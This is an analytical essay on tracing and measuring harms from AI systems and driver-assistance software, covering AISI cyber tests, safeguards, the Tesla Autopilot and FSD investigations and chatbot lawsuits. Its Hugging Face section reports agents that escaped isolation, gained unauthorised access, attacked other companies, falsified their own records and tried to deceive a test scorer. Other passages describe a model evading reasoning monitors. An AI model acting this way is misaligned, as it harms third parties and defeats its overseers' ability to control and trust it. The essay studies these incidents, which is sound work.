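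AISI's later results make that last finding less reassuring. On 1 December it reported that Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

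The test left out some protections that real companies have. The models had no safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

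At $168 each, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Human experts are scarce, which limits how many skilled attacks can happen at once, but an attacker can start many copies of a model together. If the model's safeguards failed, defenders might have only hours to respond to attacks on many networks.

OpenAI therefore relies on safeguards, including restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 83% of the time. This doesn't estimate how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals. More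 frequent refusals make misuse rarer, but they don't limit the damage from an attempt that succeeds.

The safeguards also have to control the model's own behaviour. OpenAI placed decoy targets around some of its hardest hacking tasks to see whether models would attack them instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But later in September, AISI found in a different simulation that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because a model may stay within its limits in one setting and break them in another. By then OpenAI had added a warning to its system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

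Monitoring is supposed to shorten the time to react. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can halt a task automatically. But the system card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Some repair is usually possible after hacking, but an infectious weapon could make all four parts of a severity bound fail together. One release could infect people far away, cases could multiply before doctors recognised the disease, and nobody could recall the pathogen. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A few years without an AI-assisted outbreak would be very weak evidence about the risk of harm on that scale.

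Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

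Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.1, the successor, was below CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, describes a model at that threshold as one that lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. To MCNAIR's knowledge, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated CB-2 test in May, with an earlier model.

OpenAI rates Astra High but not Critical in this field. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level, one of which was predicting how mutations would change the function of a human protein. OpenAI says the pass marks for three of the tests were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are only a substitute for measuring weapons design itself. A model that fails them might still help a skilled team in some other way, and one that passes might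 be of little practical use. Astra's results are therefore some reason to think that the worst harm is out of reach, but a weaker reason than a physical limit would be.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, ban a customer or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and pass them on, and the developer has no such control over the copies. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

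Filters and account bans run on the developer's computers, so they do not apply to copies of a model that users download. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change its weights, but users can undo much of it with further training. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might last longer. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked in open protein models, but that further training could undermine the protection.

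AISI also found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap may not hold, but if it does, people could download a model with Astra's abilities between January and April 2027. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore give defenders only months to prepare.

Publishing weights can still be reasonable if the model is too weak to do severe harm, and it gives outsiders a fixed version to study. But a developer that underestimates a model can't withdraw published weights as it could a hosted model. Before release, it therefore has to account correctly for everything users might add later, including further training, better tools and more computing power. AISI has shown that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear in tests.

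### The case that AI harms have been small

Much of the evidence so far supports a more relaxed view. The Medicare intrusion did little damage, and AISI's agents failed in their attacks. Anthropic blamed its three breaches mainly on the test set-up, and Claude had used basic techniques in them, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and further work on alignment could overcome the risk. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

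This record is good evidence that common failures of recent models usually do limited harm, so not every unsanctioned action should be treated as a near-catastrophe. It also helps identify which barriers work, such as the removal of Claude's software from PyPI. But it covers too short a period, and too many models weaker than the newest ones, to provide much evidence about rare disasters. It also leaves out harms that nobody has noticed or traced to AI.

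Not all the harms have been small. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Engadget does not say how much the AI contributed, so the outage is weak evidence about what AI made possible.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, wrote that two disclosures in nine days in July did not establish a pattern across the industry, but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

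## Harms that can be traced to a cause

Developers can learn little from the outage at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions until someone works out how much AI contributed to it. A harm is traceable if investigators can say three things about it:

1. what the system did;
2. what the people involved did;
3. what would have happened otherwise.

The hardest part of tracing a harm to its cause is usually working out what would have happened otherwise, partly because "otherwise" can mean several things. Suppose a Level 2 car hits a parked lorry while its driver reads a text message. If she had looked up, she would have braked. If the car had warned her sooner, she would have looked up. If she had been driving without the software, she might never have picked up the phone. All of these can be true of the same crash. A court may care most about what the driver should have done, while an engineer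 wants to know which change would prevent the most similar crashes.

### The 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA faced this problem 956 times in its Autopilot investigation. NHTSA sorted the crashes into eight classes:

| Class | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
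| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to tell | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| FSD Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The agency based its findings on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. Leaving out the 165 crashes that were another vehicle's fault was cautious, because an attentive driver can often avoid someone else's mistake, and some of these drivers may have been as inattentive as the rest.

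Investigators studied 143 frontal crashes in detail and had enough data in 109 of them to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 of these crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. It was therefore visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%).

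A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in about 105. The exact share of frontal crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds is uncertain because 34 of the crashes have no measurements. It would be 41% if the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34, and 65% if it was visible for longer in all of them.

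In the 135 incidents where data showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% did not steer or steered equally late. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, killing at least one person. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

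In the frontal crashes, the drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for showing that they were engaged, and they still failed to react. A check that such drivers can pass does not measure whether they are watching the road. Crashes with late or no evasive action also occurred with every version of Tesla's hardware, so a fault in one generation of cameras or computers could not explain them. These patterns appear when the crashes are considered together. Anyone looking at the Warrenton crash alone, or at most of the others alone, could reasonably blame the driver, who was responsible for watching the road.

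NHTSA then compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. In the other cars it tested, lane-centring paused when the driver turned the wheel and resumed afterwards. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Other manufacturers also tended to choose names such as "assist" or "team", which suggest shared work, whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. In NHTSA's view, these choices and the weak checks on drivers led to "foreseeable misuse", meaning that Tesla could have expected drivers to stop paying attention and should have designed for it.

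The analysis does not show how many of these crashes would have happened without Autopilot. Attentive drivers avoid most hazards that are visible for five seconds, so a collection of such crashes will contain mainly inattentive drivers, with or without Autopilot. Matching measurements for crashes in manually driven cars would have shown whether drivers using Autopilot were unusually slow to react, but NHTSA published none. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate from its data because Tesla's telemetry had gaps.

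That leaves open whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous overall, but NHTSA did not need to settle that question to find a defect. It had to show that the design created an unreasonable risk. The crash data and the comparison with other cars are good evidence that better checks on drivers would have prevented some of the crashes. Tesla could act on that finding without knowing why each driver had looked away.

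### Two drivers who said the software was on

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. If investigators had relied on his account, the crash would have looked like a serious software failure.

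The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, published preliminary findings in July that drew on data from the car. According to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

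This covers much of what investigators need to know about the software and the driver, but not why he pressed the pedal. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggests that he wanted the car to go faster, but someone who loses consciousness might also press a pedal. The data also don't show whether a differently designed car could have limited the harm, for example by questioning full acceleration on a street that was about to end. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause, and NHTSA had opened its own special investigation. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes thought to involve driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

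A crash like this can still be counted in the statistics on driver assistance. The Standing General Order covers crashes in which a Level 2 feature was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a driver's override does not by itself exempt a crash from reporting. The rule sensibly includes cases like the accidental Autosteer overrides, but it also means that not every reported crash is a software failure.

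After the Fairfield patrol-car crash of October 2026, the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, but no data had been published to check his statement against. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* describes dashcam footage of the impact from the patrol car and another vehicle, but cameras outside the Tesla can't show which software was running. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) reports that a week after the crash, police had not said whether the car had given warnings, whether the driver had responded, or what technical data they had collected.

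The driver's admission that he was asleep is more believable because it hardly helps him, but a sleeping driver cannot know what the car was doing when it hit the patrol car. If FSD was on, it failed to respond to cones and flares, and Tesla's monitoring failed to stop a sleeping man from using it. If only cruise control was on, he may have misunderstood which feature he was using. If no feature was on, he simply fell asleep at the wheel. Tesla would need a different fix in each of the first two cases and might need none in the third.

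The logs could probably distinguish these possibilities, as they did in Katy. Digital Trends describes a similar crash in Fullerton, California, in June 2024, when a Tesla hit a parked police car. The driver said he had been using "self-drive" mode while on his phone, but police did not confirm which system was on, or whether any was. An engineer can learn very little from such a case, even if the driver was telling the truth.

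### The breach of Hugging Face

AI agents can leave a much fuller record than cars do, because they write down their reasoning as well as their actions. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best test so far of how much investigators can learn from that record. OpenAI published its own account in August 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

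The behaviour began two months before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces it to training runs in May, when some agents received tasks that needed files they could not access. They looked for ways around this in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages to agents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
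| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through it | One team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to it | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded it until it failed | Took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
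| 7–9 July | Built a new message board and found another way onto the internet | Restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, then connected the agents to the breach |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. According to METR, the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They used passwords that people had accidentally exposed online, exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

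OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible when Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. These matches identified the attacker without any need to guess its motives.

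To explain why the agents did it, METR used about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Its researchers matched messages to the agents that wrote them, and in a random sample of 100 messages they found the author often enough to conclude that their records covered well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also reconstructed when each action took place. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

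The first explanation, as Fortune (2026) described it in July, was that the agents were trying to steal answers from Hugging Face's datasets to help them pass the test. METR concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to compute the correct answers within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would inspect their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They hoped that records of earlier tests on Hugging Face would help them deceive it.

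The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the computed answers and passed. Their false belief about the test therefore probably helped cause a real attack on another company. Nobody could have discovered this by examining the damage at Hugging Face, because it would look much the same whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer.

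METR's evidence for the motive is strong but incomplete. The agents discussed the scorer at length before the attack, and many wrote that they thought their tasks were impossible, which gave them little reason to look for honest solutions. But the agents had also worked out how to falsify parts of their own records, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 agents (about 7%). All the cases it found were small experiments, though it could not rule out better-hidden cases. Cars do not present this problem, because a Tesla's data recorder is not trying to pass a test.

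The volume of material also forced METR's researchers to rely on AI for much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

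The account is weakest on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI's report strongly supports the claim that the agents could not have mounted the attack as they did without Artifactory, their main route to the internet. It is less clear that stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the breach. OpenAI took Artifactory offline in early July, and agents found a new way through it within days of the restart. Removing the impossible tasks might have removed the reason to cheat, but no one has published a test of this. METR could not run one on the model that did about 95% of the work, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

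An experiment would also help explain how the model came to behave like this. OpenAI says it trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that some of this training took place while agents could use the unauthorised notes and internet access. Training may therefore have rewarded the behaviour that later led to the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the training, although METR had already called on developers to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder.

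OpenAI can close a route to the internet without knowing why agents used it, but if training taught them to try to get around every obstacle, they may look for another route, as they did in July.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

When someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, there may be a complete record of what the chatbot wrote. The cause can still be very hard to establish, because the conversations cover only part of what was happening in the person's life.

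In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

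The parents of Adam Raine say in their lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use. Both sides rely on the same conversations, and even if both describe them accurately, that does not settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a chatbot can urge someone to seek help many times and still make his situation worse.

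A ChatGPT user's suicide may have nothing to do with the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine per 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them each year, or almost 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would have talked to it shortly before they died, and some would have talked about suicide. A user's suicide alone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. The chatbot's messages are better evidence, particularly if they discouraged the user from confiding in family.

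By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, and nobody could pick them out from the other 72,000. If it lowered the risk by 1%, about 720 fewer people would die, and the prevented deaths would give nobody a reason to sue. Lawsuits can reveal dangerous replies, but not whether the product causes more deaths than it prevents.

NHTSA asked whether Tesla's checks on drivers suited Autopilot, a question easier to answer than whether each driver would have lived without it. Investigators could likewise ask whether a chatbot kept talking when it should have directed someone to human help, and whether this happened often in long conversations. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of harm done by GPT-4o, four of them over suicides. Seven cases chosen by lawyers are not a representative sample of users, but if their records showed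 the same failure at the same stage, OpenAI would know what to fix.

A developer can also replay such a conversation with a revised model to see whether its replies improve. This exposes no one to harm, but it can't show how the person would have responded, and the real conversation would have gone differently after the first changed reply. To measure the effect on deaths, researchers would need to link chatbot use to health records and compare similar people, while strongly protecting their privacy.

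### What the user could have done anyway

Misuse adds a person who intends the harm. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police found that he had asked ChatGPT for information while planning it. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers had contained information already available online. If so, ChatGPT may have saved him some searching without making the attack possible. But public information can be hard to find, understand and put together, so its being online does not show that a particular person could have used it without help.

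An AI model's counterfactual contribution is the difference it makes compared with whatever the user would have done without it. Suppose that one in 100 people who try to do some kind of damage succeed without AI, and three in 100 succeed with it. Of the three successes, one would have been expected anyway, so the model accounts for two-thirds of them on average. In general, if a model multiplies the chance of success by *R*, its share of the successes is

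1 − 1/*R*

This assumes that the model never causes someone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The share applies to the whole group, and an investigator looking at one attacker usually cannot tell whether he would have succeeded without help. The share exceeds one half when *R* is above 2. Some American courts use a doubling of risk in a similar way when deciding whether a chemical probably caused a particular person's illness.

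A trial can estimate *R* by giving some people the model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which is not a meaningful difference. Pooled results for individual tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 1.4, AI would account for about 29% of successes in the group that had it. At the top of the range it would account for 62%, and at the bottom it would have made people less likely to succeed.

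The result is evidence against the claim that models of that time turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. It provides less evidence about experts, who may gain more because they can recognise a good answer, and no direct evidence about the stronger models released since.

With hacking, the developer's logs can show much more of the model's contribution. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025. The difference Claude made could be much smaller than that share, because a state has skilled hackers of its own who might have attacked some of the same thirty organisations more slowly. In another case from 2025, Anthropic described a seller of ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files, who seemed unable to build or repair his product without Claude. Claude may have done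 a similar share of the work in that case but made a far greater difference.

For that reason, a developer has to estimate what different kinds of user can do without its model, which it can't learn from logs of their conversations. It can look at a user's earlier work, as Anthropic's investigators could with some criminals, or run trials with people of similar skill. But trials are slow, and the models tested in the one with 153 beginners were no longer the newest when its results appeared.

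## A system that stays the same long enough to study

Like trials of AI models, studies of Tesla's software can go out of date, because the company can send a new version to its cars while investigators are still working out what went wrong with an old one.

A failure rate measured on one version of a system may not hold for the next. Suppose a car's software drives 300 million miles without hitting a stopped lorry. By the 3/*n* rule, its makers can say with 95% confidence that it hits one less than once in 100 million miles. If they then release an update that only changes the colour of a menu, the 300 million miles still count, but if the update retrains the part that recognises lorries, those miles may no longer be evidence of how often the car hits one. The old miles count only if the update didn't affect what causes the failure, so the makers can't be more confident that the old rate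 applies to the new version than they are that the update left that cause unchanged.

Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary software did not affect a particular part, because separate parts do separate jobs. This is much harder when one neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, because retraining it to slow down near schools could also change how it responds to a cyclist. Tesla says version 15 of FSD upgrades every part of such a network.

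Fixing a fault at once protects a maker's customers, but it cuts short the record that would have shown how common the fault was, and the fix itself is unproven at first. Makers can get a good measurement by leaving the software alone for a year, but the known fault goes on hurting people during that time.

They can ease the dilemma by releasing a fix on its own, so that a fall in crashes afterwards is decent evidence that it worked. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla instead combined a new vision encoder (the part that turns camera images into a form the rest of the network can use) with changes to navigation, speed control and driver monitoring. If crashes become rarer in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of these changes was responsible.

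### The reduced-visibility investigation

NHTSA's case on FSD in poor visibility shows what happens when the software changes faster than an investigation can move.

| Date | Tesla's software | The investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and adds a system to detect poor visibility and warn the driver | |
| 28 November 2023 | | A Tesla using FSD has a fatal crash in poor visibility |
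| 27 June 2024 | | Tesla reports the crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins an update to the warning system | |
| 17 October 2024 | | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| December 2024 | Version 13.2.1 handles blocked cameras better, according to its release notes | |
| April 2025 | Tesla says "direct photon-counting" stops glare from degrading its cameras | |
| October 2025 | Version 14 | |
| 18 March 2026 | | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis |
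| 2 July 2026 | | NHTSA sends 24 further requests |
| 21 November 2026 | Version 15 begins to reach customers | |

Radar can measure the distance to a vehicle through fog, dust or the glare of a low sun. Without radar, FSD depends on its cameras, and the driver depends on the car to detect when the cameras can't see enough. In November 2024, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* whether FSD could perform adequately in fairly common conditions like these.

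NHTSA narrowed its description of the suspected defect as it learned more. In October 2024, it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it described a failure to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

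The only public figure for how much the update could help is Tesla's estimate that it may have affected three of the nine crashes. Nine crashes are too few to generalise from. If they were a random sample of all such crashes, the share that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. And an earlier warning prevents a crash only if the driver responds to it.

In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed "the update" or which cars had it, and its documents leave some doubt about which update it meant. In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA said it lacked this information right after describing the warning-system update. In the document that closed the earlier stage on the same day, it said so after Tesla's claim about photon-counting, which apparently means giving the network raw camera-sensor readings instead of a processed picture.

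The missing dates affect how NHTSA can interpret the six more recent incidents it has added to the case. If the cars involved had the new warning system, the incidents would be evidence that the update was not enough. If they didn't, the incidents would add to the evidence against the old version but would not test the update. NHTSA already suspects that the update did not fix the fault.

The letter of 2 July 2026 was partly an attempt to reconstruct this history. NHTSA asked which FSD version and firmware each crashed car was running and whether it had either of two named updates. It also asked for the date and hardware of every release that included photon-counting. For each change related to the suspected defect, Tesla had to give the reduction in crashes it had expected and the reduction it had found. Because cars were still changing, NHTSA asked about changes that Tesla might make in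 the next 120 days.

NHTSA asked Tesla to define "regressions", a metric that appears often in the company's internal documents. Engineers usually call it a regression when something that worked in one version stops working in the next. The agency also wanted to know whether Tesla's definition had changed over time. If it had, a fall in regressions from one version to the next might reflect only a new way of counting.

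NHTSA also asked Tesla why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether it had tested the effect on drivers. People learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, so a quieter one can be reasonable. But a driver who is not looking at the screen will miss a silent warning.

NHTSA asked for the software version in each crash, but it asked for mileage only by month, car model and driving mode. Even complete answers wouldn't let the agency calculate a crash rate for any one version in a month when several were on the road.

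After the Fairfield crash in October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as under way, and by early December NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the case. Tesla had released versions 13, 14 and 15 during the more than two years the case had been open.

Whether the nine crashes are still evidence about a car running version 15 depends on their cause. If glare overwhelmed the camera's sensor, the information was lost before it reached the software, and a new encoder cannot restore it. If the picture contained enough information and the network misread it, the new encoder may have fixed the fault. NHTSA has not published a finding on which happened.

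### What Tesla's fleet can measure before the next version

How much anyone can learn about a version depends on how many miles it drives before its successor arrives:

*n* = cars × miles per car per day × days

Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, or about 6 billion a month, but that includes manual driving. The number of FSD customers is a better starting point for estimating FSD miles. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports about 1.7 million paying customers in late 2026. If each drives 10 miles a day with FSD on, as assumed in the earlier example of a faulty update, they cover 17 million miles a day, or about 510 million a month.

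Version 14.3.9 began to reach cars on 4 September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026), 78 days before version 15 did. Version 14 lasted about 400 days, during which Tesla had an average of about 1.3 million customers. The table compares these two periods with a hypothetical first wave of 50,000 cars that use a new version for two weeks, assuming that 1% of miles involve glare, fog or dust bad enough to impair the cameras.

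| Version | Miles | Limit if no failure occurs in any conditions | Limit if no failure occurs in poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, two weeks | 7 million | 1 in 2.3 million miles | 1 in 23,000 miles |
| Version 14.3.9, 78 days | 1.3 billion | 1 in 440 million miles | 1 in 4.4 million miles |
| All of version 14, 400 days | 5.3 billion | 1 in 1.8 billion miles | 1 in 18 million miles |

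The fleet is easily large enough to measure common failures. Tesla counts one major collision for every 6 million FSD miles. At that rate, version 14.3.9 would have had about 220 major collisions in 78 days, enough to measure its collision rate to within about 13%. At the human death rate used by Kalra and Paddock, the same miles would include about 14 deaths, enough to measure the death rate only to within about 50%. Measuring it to within 20% would take 17 months at the same daily mileage, and Tesla began replacing version 14 after 13 months.

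The evidence is much weaker for poor visibility. Even if version 14.3.9 had never crashed in glare, fog or dust, its record could have shown only that it crashes less than once per 4.4 million miles in those conditions. FSD averages one major collision per 6 million miles, so that would not have been enough to show that this version was as safe in poor visibility as FSD is overall.

Checking whether a fix worked is harder still. If Tesla's warning update prevented a third of visibility crashes, the most that the company's own estimate suggests, nine crashes before the update would become six on average over the same number of miles after it. But if the update did nothing, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of six or fewer crashes.

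These estimates are generous to Tesla, because an update takes time to reach every car and not every car runs the same software. Cars with the older HW3 computer use a reduced version of FSD called "v14.3 Lite", so a "version 14" crash rate would mix at least two systems. Musk told shareholders in December that HW3 has about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, and Tesla hasn't said whether HW3 cars will get version 15.

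The same arithmetic helps to judge the claim by Phil Duan, who leads some of Tesla's self-driving work, that version 15 is "25x safer than v14 across the fleet". If he meant major collisions, version 15 would have one about every 150 million miles. To support that rate, Tesla would need 450 million miles without a major collision, which is 26 days of driving by all 1.7 million customers, or about two and a half years by a first wave of 50,000. Duan made the claim as the release was beginning, and *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports that he also said the difference shows up only over millions of miles. Tesla has not published its evidence, which presumably came from interventions, simulations or test drives.

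Monthly crash counts can't settle the matter either. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes reported for July 2026 with Tesla driver assistance on, four of them fatal. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three* cites Electrek's figure of 264 for September, the highest so far. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Tesla's count of FSD customers also grew by about 18% between the second and third quarters, and the September reports included a crash from May. The counts combine Autopilot and FSD, and Tesla blacks out the software version in the published reports, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*.

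An update can also change how the company records failures. In version 14, a driver who took over from FSD had to choose a reason from a menu: parking, navigation, critical or other. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners always pressed "critical" out of irritation. Version 15 removed the menu. Tesla has not said whether these answers fed into its "critical intervention rate", but if they did, removing the menu would have lowered the rate even if the driving had not improved.

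Version 14.3.9 also complicates the crash count. It lets FSD take over from a person driving manually if a collision is imminent and automatic braking may not be enough. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on during the five seconds before impact. Unless Tesla treats these cases separately, a crash that FSD took over too late to prevent would count as an FSD crash, even though a person had been driving until the last moment.

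### The same name, a different model

Leading AI models replace one another faster than major versions of FSD do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, counted 17 changes of leader on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. Researchers therefore typically have roughly seven weeks to study a model while it is the most capable, though people go on using it after it loses the lead.

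Seven weeks is long enough to count a large chatbot's frequent failures, but too short to study harms that develop slowly. A six-month study of whether users become dependent on a chatbot would span about four changes in the leading model. Its findings might be sound but apply to a model that most participants had stopped using halfway through.

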